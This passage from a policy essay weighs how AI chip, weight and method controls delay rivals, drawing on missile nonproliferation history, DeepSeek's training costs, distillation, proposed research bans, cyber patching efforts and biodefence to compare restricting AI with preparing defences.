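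North Korea did not test the resulting missile, the Musudan, until 2016, and only one test seems to have succeeded. Some of the delay was probably deliberate, since North Korea had deployed the missile without testing it. The engine was also hard to copy because its designers had put it inside the fuel tank to save space. North Korea had much more success with the third engine, the Soviet RD-250. Ukraine arrested two North Koreans in 2011 for seeking secret information about rocket engines, and by 2017 a version of the RD-250 was powering North Korea's first working intercontinental missiles.

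Analysts still disagree about what this success means. The missile expert Michael Elleman thought North Korea had probably imported the engines, while an American official said intelligence suggested it could make its own. If Elleman was right, the country had found a supplier and may have lacked the skill even after three decades, but if the official was right, practice on the first two engines had prepared its engineers for the third. Know-how is still moving between countries in either case. *Russian security assistance is creating problems on the Korean Peninsula* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) says that Russia improved a missile it had received from North Korea, and refers to reports about the know-how for producing the better version.

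### What is tacit in AI

AI research needs fewer manual skills than missile building, partly because a training program can be copied exactly, while two castings of the same explosive may differ. Researchers still need judgement about which ideas to pursue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Researchers learn to recognise which ideas will work at scale partly by running large experiments, so a shortage of chips also limits how many people can acquire this judgement.

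Tacit knowledge can also be built into a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now laboratories buy a machine that does the work. Similarly, free AI software packages let newcomers use methods that once took a specialist team to get working.

Buying equipment does not remove the need for skill. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its nuclear programme, but MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute much of the programme's slow progress to a lack of skilled staff.

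### How methods spread

Published methods spread within months. In December 2024 an American researcher, Keller Jordan, published a blog post describing a training method called Muon. Two months later, the Chinese company Moonshot reported that a version for larger models needed about half the usual compute. In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a further refinement of Muon.

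American export rules generally do not cover published research, so the main control is developers' own decisions to withhold it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If rivals take about as long to use a new method as Moonshot took with Muon, a six-month delay would nearly double the time before they benefit.

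Governments have found it hard to suppress ideas that outsiders can work out. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It won a preliminary injunction but dropped the case six months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi say the lawsuit drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

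Secrecy cannot prevent independent rediscovery either. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing its training method. On a single day four months later, DeepSeek and Moonshot both published methods for training similar models. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Rivals already knew from o1's release that the approach worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the Soviet Union similarly learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. It turned its modest research effort into a top priority in 1945.

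#### Staff

When researchers change jobs, they take their judgement with them. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had worked on o1 and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. California, where many leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Employers can sue over trade secrets, as xAI did in August 2025 when it accused a former engineer of taking confidential files. But it is much easier to prove that someone copied a file than that they remembered which experiments had failed.

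The American "deemed export" rule on foreign staff does not apply to permanent residents, and the 2025 rule on AI covered model weights but not training methods. A broader rule would hurt the developers it was meant to protect, since many of their researchers are foreign.

It might not slow China much, either. A 2025 Hoover Institution study of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had some experience in the United States. China now worries about losing such people too. News outlets reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports.

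#### Theft

In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese companies. He began uploading the files in 2022, more than three years before the conviction, so the conviction could not have kept them inside Google. The case did not show that anyone had built a comparable system from the files. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, doing so would take a large team and a lot of trial and error.

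### DeepSeek's methods and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, shows what a skilled team can do with restricted chips. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that exchanged data more slowly to comply with the first American export rule. According to the model's technical report, engineers worked around this by setting aside part of each chip to handle communication and arranging the work so that chips could calculate while data was still moving. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The model had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduced the number of calculations.

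The report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said explicitly that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. Many commentators still treated it as the cost of becoming a frontier developer.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, almost 300 times the published figure. The published figure is roughly the cost of repeating the final training run for someone who already knows exactly what to do. SemiAnalysis's estimate is closer to the cost of owning the equipment needed to find that out, although the servers also ran the finished models and did other work. The difference is a rough guide to how much a follower can save by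 learning the method from a good paper.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who supports chip controls, argued in January 2025 that V3 cost roughly what one should expect. He said that costs were falling about fourfold a year and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei had a commercial interest in the argument, but combining hardware and pretraining estimates gives a similar rate.

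The chip controls probably influenced DeepSeek's methods, since engineers with faster connections between chips would have had less reason to develop workarounds. But the controls did not keep the results scarce, because DeepSeek published the weights and methods and, in February 2025, released some of its supporting software. American developers could use all of this on better chips.

### Distillation

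Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, lets a follower acquire some of a model's abilities without having its weights or knowing how its developer trained it. DeepSeek measured the benefit in its January 2025 paper on R1, its reasoning model. A medium-sized model that DeepSeek trained to reason by trial and error solved 47 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same model solved 73 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on R1's outputs.

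Distillation can also be fast. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions reported in early 2025 that they had improved an open model's reasoning by training it on 1,000 examples from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. However, they started from a capable open model that someone else had already paid to train.

The main control is the leading American developers' terms of service, which forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. Developers can close the accounts of customers who do. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If the accusation is right, closing accounts one at a time had not prevented large-scale copying. Developers can also limit what users see, as OpenAI did when it hid o1's full reasoning,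 partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, the same week that Chen credited DeepSeek with independent discovery, and both claims may be true. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained text written by AI models. Distillation can explain some of a follower's progress, but not methods such as DeepSeek's handling of slow chips, which a chatbot's answers would not have revealed.

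### Proposals to restrict AI research

Some researchers want an international agreement that bans certain kinds of AI research, because chip controls would weaken as methods improved. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because new ideas often need little equipment. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips to develop, and eight H100s cost about $200,000. The American threshold for renting chips to Chinese companies is 95 times larger than a cluster of eight H100s, and the paper identifies no reliable way to find every cluster that small. Sastry and colleagues add that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

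Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the next step, testing an idea at scale, because that takes a data centre. The number of people to watch is also fairly small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates the number at thousands or tens of thousands.

The paper lists 28 ways to check or support compliance. Some have good precedents. American nuclear plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978, and an American financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Other precedents are weaker. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, but none ever has. An AI system could also review a laboratory's code and report only violations, which would protect commercial secrets, though inspectors would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system.

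The paper informally estimates that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, mainly because most people and companies obey the law, though it calls this figure speculative. The estimate seems plausible for companies such as OpenAI, which could not easily hide a large project or raise money for an illegal one. It seems less plausible for a secret government project, because the staff would be obeying their own state.

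The proposal also doesn't specify which research to ban, and that may be the hardest part. A method for training models more cheaply helps a hospital as well as a developer of dangerous systems. Inspectors would need to read code and interview scientists, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. If only some countries agreed to a ban, researchers elsewhere would continue. A ban is therefore more realistic as part of a broad halt than as a way for one country to slow another.

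### Leaks and unequal compute

Whether a better method helps the leader or a rival more depends on who already has it. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the rival has 10, and the leader has a secret method that triples what each unit can do. The leader then has 300 units of effective compute, 30 times as much as the rival. If the method leaks, the rival has 30 units, and the leader has only 10 times as much.

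Now suppose neither side has the method until someone publishes it. Both then triple their effective compute, to 300 and 30. The leader is still ten times ahead, but the gap has grown from 90 units to 270. If the method works better in large runs, tripling the leader's effective compute but only doubling the rival's, the leader ends up 15 times ahead. Much of what DeepSeek published may have helped American developers in this way, because they had more chips to use it on.

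Either event lets the rival reach a dangerous capability sooner. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a threefold gain in efficiency saves ln 3 / ln 4 years, or about nine and a half months. The delays from secrecy and chip controls add together. A fivefold penalty on chips delays a rival by 14 months, and a threefold advantage from secret methods extends that to 23. A single leak would remove the extra nine months at once but leave the chip penalty in place.

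### When AI does the research

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in the 1990s that tacit knowledge was a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. Programmers then had to write out the rules a machine followed, and they couldn't do that for judgement. Today's models learn from examples, so they can pick up skills that nobody has put into words. A small group with a good open-weight model already has help with programming and fixing errors, which it would once have had to hire people for.

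The judgement gained from large, secret experiments is harder to get from a model trained on public text, because little of it is published. But a leading developer could train a model on its own code and records of failed experiments. The model's weights would then contain some of the developer's tacit knowledge, and someone who stole them could gain that knowledge without hiring the staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* accordingly includes, among its 28 measures, keeping models that can do AI research from spreading.

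Such models would also make a research ban harder to enforce. A government can interview scientists and stop them at an airport, as Russia did in 1992, but AI systems that do research can be copied, and some might run on ordinary computers. According to the paper, inspectors would have one advantage, because people would object less to constant monitoring of AI systems than of human beings.

More knowledge might also survive a long halt in AI development than would survive a halt in bomb-making. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that if nobody designed nuclear weapons for about two generations, the skill might die out and people would have to reinvent it. But if a model could do AI research before the halt, anyone who kept a copy could use it to do that research again.

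## What a delay is worth and what it costs to obtain

Controls on AI chips, weights and methods seem to delay rivals and criminals by months, whereas being refused a rocket engine delayed India by years. The value of any delay depends on what defenders do before it ends.

As an invented example, suppose that criminals with a new hacking ability would cause $10 billion of damage a year until defences are complete, and that the defences take three years to build. If work starts six months before criminals get the ability, society is exposed for two and a half years and loses $25 billion. A control that delays the criminals by another six months reduces the loss to $20 billion. But if nobody starts work until the first attack, society is exposed for three years and loses $30 billion, and the control postpones that loss without reducing it.

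### Using a lead for defence

The developer that first reaches a dangerous capability can use it to protect others. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a leading model that finds software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The leader also has more chips, so it can run more copies of its model. That could keep its defences ahead even if performance reached a ceiling and rivals' models caught up.

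Pilz and colleagues qualify this argument in several ways. The leader's advantage is large against an individual but small against a state that can train a model nearly as good. Developers may not build defences unless governments pay them to, and defensive systems may need legal permission to enter sensitive networks. Some capabilities may favour the attacker however large the lead. For instance, an excellent model of proteins might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed.

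Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) makes a broader case for using the time. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it, and when it becomes widely available. Governments can therefore lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access or by testing models well enough to foresee the danger earlier. Much of the work Toner suggests for this period, such as training the staff of power and water companies, planning for recovery after an attack and stockpiling protective equipment, doesn't involve AI.

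Governments can also use the time to build institutions that detect new dangers. Britain's AISI has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it had earlier results to compare with when those abilities jumped in April 2026.

International agreements usually take much longer. The Hague Code of Conduct, under which states promise restraint on ballistic missiles and announce launches in advance, dates from 2002, fifteen years after the MTCR. It has more than 140 members but doesn't cover cruise missiles or drones. In AI, the think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial US–China dialogue since 2019. Its participants have published essays on whether the two governments could coordinate against misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups. Such talks are unlikely to produce a treaty within a buffer of a few months.

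### Missile defence and cheap drones

Missile defences improved greatly while export controls were delaying the spread of better missiles. The US Army eventually claimed that in the 1991 Gulf War its Patriot system had succeeded against about 70 per cent of the Scuds it engaged over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel. Some outside critics thought the true rate was close to zero. In the 2003 invasion, improved Patriots stopped all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened coalition forces. Israel and the United States began developing the Arrow interceptor in 1988, and Israel deployed it in 2000.

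The comparison between the two wars is rough, because Iraq fired different and mostly shorter-range missiles in 2003, and UN inspections had done more than export controls to keep it from getting better ones. Still, defenders clearly made good use of the twelve years, although they never achieved a complete defence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, point to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to make nuclear missiles obsolete but failed despite heavy spending.

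Cheap drones then made these defences very expensive to use. In 2017 General David Perkins of the US Army said that an American ally had shot down a $200 quadcopter with a Patriot missile costing about $3 million. In December 2023 Politico reported that Pentagon officials were worried that the US Navy was firing roughly $2 million missiles at Houthi drones worth about $2,000. The newest Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million according to US Army budgets, while CSIS assumes that a Russian-made Shahed drone costs $35,000.

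| Interceptor | Cost | Target | Cost | Interceptor's cost as a multiple of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2017 | $3 million | Small quadcopter | $200 | 15,000 |
| US Navy missile, 2023 | $2 million | Houthi drone | $2,000 | 1,000 |
| Newest Patriot | $4 million | Shahed | $35,000 | 114 |
| Ukrainian Sting drone | $2,500 | Shahed | $35,000 | 0.07 |

These ratios can be misleading, because a defender should compare the cost of an interceptor with the damage it prevents. Firing a $4 million missile makes sense if it saves a power station. Supply is the tighter limit. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, while by Ukraine's count Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones that July alone.

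Ukraine found that it could stop Shaheds more cheaply with small drones that chase and ram them. One such drone, the Sting, reportedly costs about $2,500, so the cost ratio favours the defender, although some Shaheds still get through. The delay had given defenders time to prepare for the fast, expensive missiles they expected, but it helped less against slow, cheap weapons, which required a different defence.

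### Patching before the attackers arrive

A software fix can protect millions of computers at almost no extra cost, whereas a missile interceptor can be used only once. Early access to a hacking model should therefore be very valuable to defenders, provided that people can write and install the fixes in time.

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. It first gave the model to about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join. Well-staffed organisations benefited quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two Firefox versions earlier.

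Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Anthropic and its contractors had reported 5,087 of them to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. Anthropic had said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

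*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the same dashboard showed 421 fixes when the project was almost five months old. Maintainers were therefore fixing about 100 flaws a month in the autumn. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 known flaws that remained, whereas the open-weight GLM-5.3 came four months after Mythos Preview.

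The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of a sample as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. The rate of repair is also uncertain, because the dashboard showed more than twice as many fixes as Anthropic's detailed ledger. Anthropic says it probably misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them.

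Evidence about actual attacks is mixed. In August Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of the year but that the number attackers exploited had not. Restricted access may have helped limit attacks, since that period ended before GLM-5.3 came out, or the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

The autumn was worse. On 21 October the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Borek and Linksvayer stress in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* that companies and website operators still had to install the fixes. Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert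 (2026) reconsidered his earlier views after that month's wave of critical flaws, though he thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working".

A delay of months is too short to fix some systems. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades, because they cannot be switched off, need old software to work, or depend on a supplier that has gone out of business. They accept that frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser are much easier to defend.

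Basic precautions can protect organisations that patch slowly, but perhaps for less time than experts recently thought. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in 2026 that attackers using AI had so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and exposed services. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models, tested without their safeguards, had broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, anyone may be able to download a model this capable by mid-2027.

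### Biological defences take longer

A biological defence usually has to reach people rather than computers. Britain authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Scientists have not developed a vaccine against HIV after four decades of work. Manufacturing and distributing a vaccine takes more time, during which a contagious virus keeps spreading.

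A few months' warning of what AI can do would not be enough time to develop a vaccine, particularly as defenders may not know which pathogen an attacker will choose. Toner therefore suggests preparations that work against many pathogens, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, disease monitoring and stockpiles of masks. A government can stockpile masks in months, although new drugs take years to develop.

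Preventing an attack may be more practical than treating its victims. In an undated essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that an attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous pathogens, and governments can track other materials. These measures work however the attacker learned what to do, so they remain useful after an AI control fails.

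Chip controls may do little against some biological tools. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. The American threshold for renting chips to Chinese companies is 760 H100s, which could perform that many operations in minutes.

Toner reckons that the buffer for one biological danger had already begun in 2025. OpenAI said that year that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

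### Armed drones and lost sales

While the United States refused to sell armed drones to most countries, China sold them widely. According to SIPRI data that Al Jazeera reported in January 2023, China had delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over the previous decade, and the United States had delivered 12, all to Britain and France. The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 18 countries acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of them bought from China.

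Even without its restrictions, the United States would not have won all of those sales, because Chinese drones were much cheaper. But single orders can be large. In 2020 the State Department valued a proposed sale of 18 armed MQ-9B drones to the United Arab Emirates at up to $2.97 billion. The restrictions also reduced Washington's influence, since a buyer of American drones depends on the United States for spare parts and training and accepts conditions on how it uses the drones.

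Some customers did end up with worse drones. An American inspector general reported in 2019 that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4s fully working. This advantage also faded as other sellers improved. Turkey, an MTCR member, has sold its TB2 drone to more than 30 countries. The TB2 carries far less than 500 kilograms, so exporting it does not trigger the presumption of denial.

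### What chip controls cost

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the US government halted sales of its H20 chip in April 2025, and said it would lose another $8 billion in sales the following quarter because of the halt. Economists including Matteo Crosignani of the New York Federal Reserve estimated in 2024 that American suppliers affected by export controls on Chinese firms had together lost $130 billion in stock market value. That figure reflects investors' expectations at the time, not lost annual income.

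Selling China a million H200 chips might have shortened its lag in AI by about two months. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, refusing the sale would give up $30 billion in revenue, or very roughly $15 billion for each month of delay. The true loss would be smaller if Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for other buyers, as it often can when AI chips are scarce. Beijing blocked most of these sales anyway.

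Enforcement costs the government much less, and it may be spending too little. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in 2024 for all its work. The servers in the Supermicro smuggling case alone were allegedly worth 13 times as much. Hendrycks and colleagues want a much more thorough system, in which sellers record every transfer of an advanced chip, inspectors visit data centres and chips transmit their location. Such a system would cost more and would also require law-abiding owners to accept constant monitoring.

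Allies' loss of trust is harder to measure. After the June 2026 directive cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, Woodward and Rogoyski advised other countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware and pool resources with their neighbours. Allies may continue such precautions long after the United States has lifted a control, just as India kept developing its own rocket engine. The alternatives they build make later American controls less effective.

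### Restrict, delay or prepare

Hendrycks and colleagues favour strict nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small rogue states. They would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, guard model weights closely and require developers to block malicious users. For rivalry between great powers, they propose a separate strategy based on threats of sabotage. They also say that technologies that mainly help defenders should spread widely.

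Their position depends on a dangerous capability continuing to need an amount of compute that governments can track. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between models' training compute and their benchmark scores. But this is weak support for a lasting control, because the compute needed for any given score falls every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Strict controls make more sense for the largest training runs, which still need huge numbers of chips, than for a fixed capability that may soon need only a few.

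People who favor using controls to gain time accept that the capability will spread. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, say it may sometimes be rational to limit irresponsible actors' access to compute to gain time. Toner supports keeping new models private for a while but opposes trying to contain them indefinitely. This position depends on defenders finishing something important before the delay ends. They did so for Firefox but have not for much open-source software, and it is doubtful that they can for vaccines. Toner acknowledges that very fast progress, or several new threats at once, could make the delay too short.

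Kapoor and Narayanan would leave AI development mostly open and invest in resilience. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure, but think governments trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then commercial access and perhaps research. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years and have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly urges governments to reduce the harm AI does once it has spread, because controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

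The case for openness depends on defenders gaining at least as much as attackers from the same tools, or being able to stop attackers at a later step, and on governments paying for the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has been poor at this. In May 2025, for example, President Trump gave officials 90 days to replace the federal rules on screening DNA orders, and they missed the deadline.
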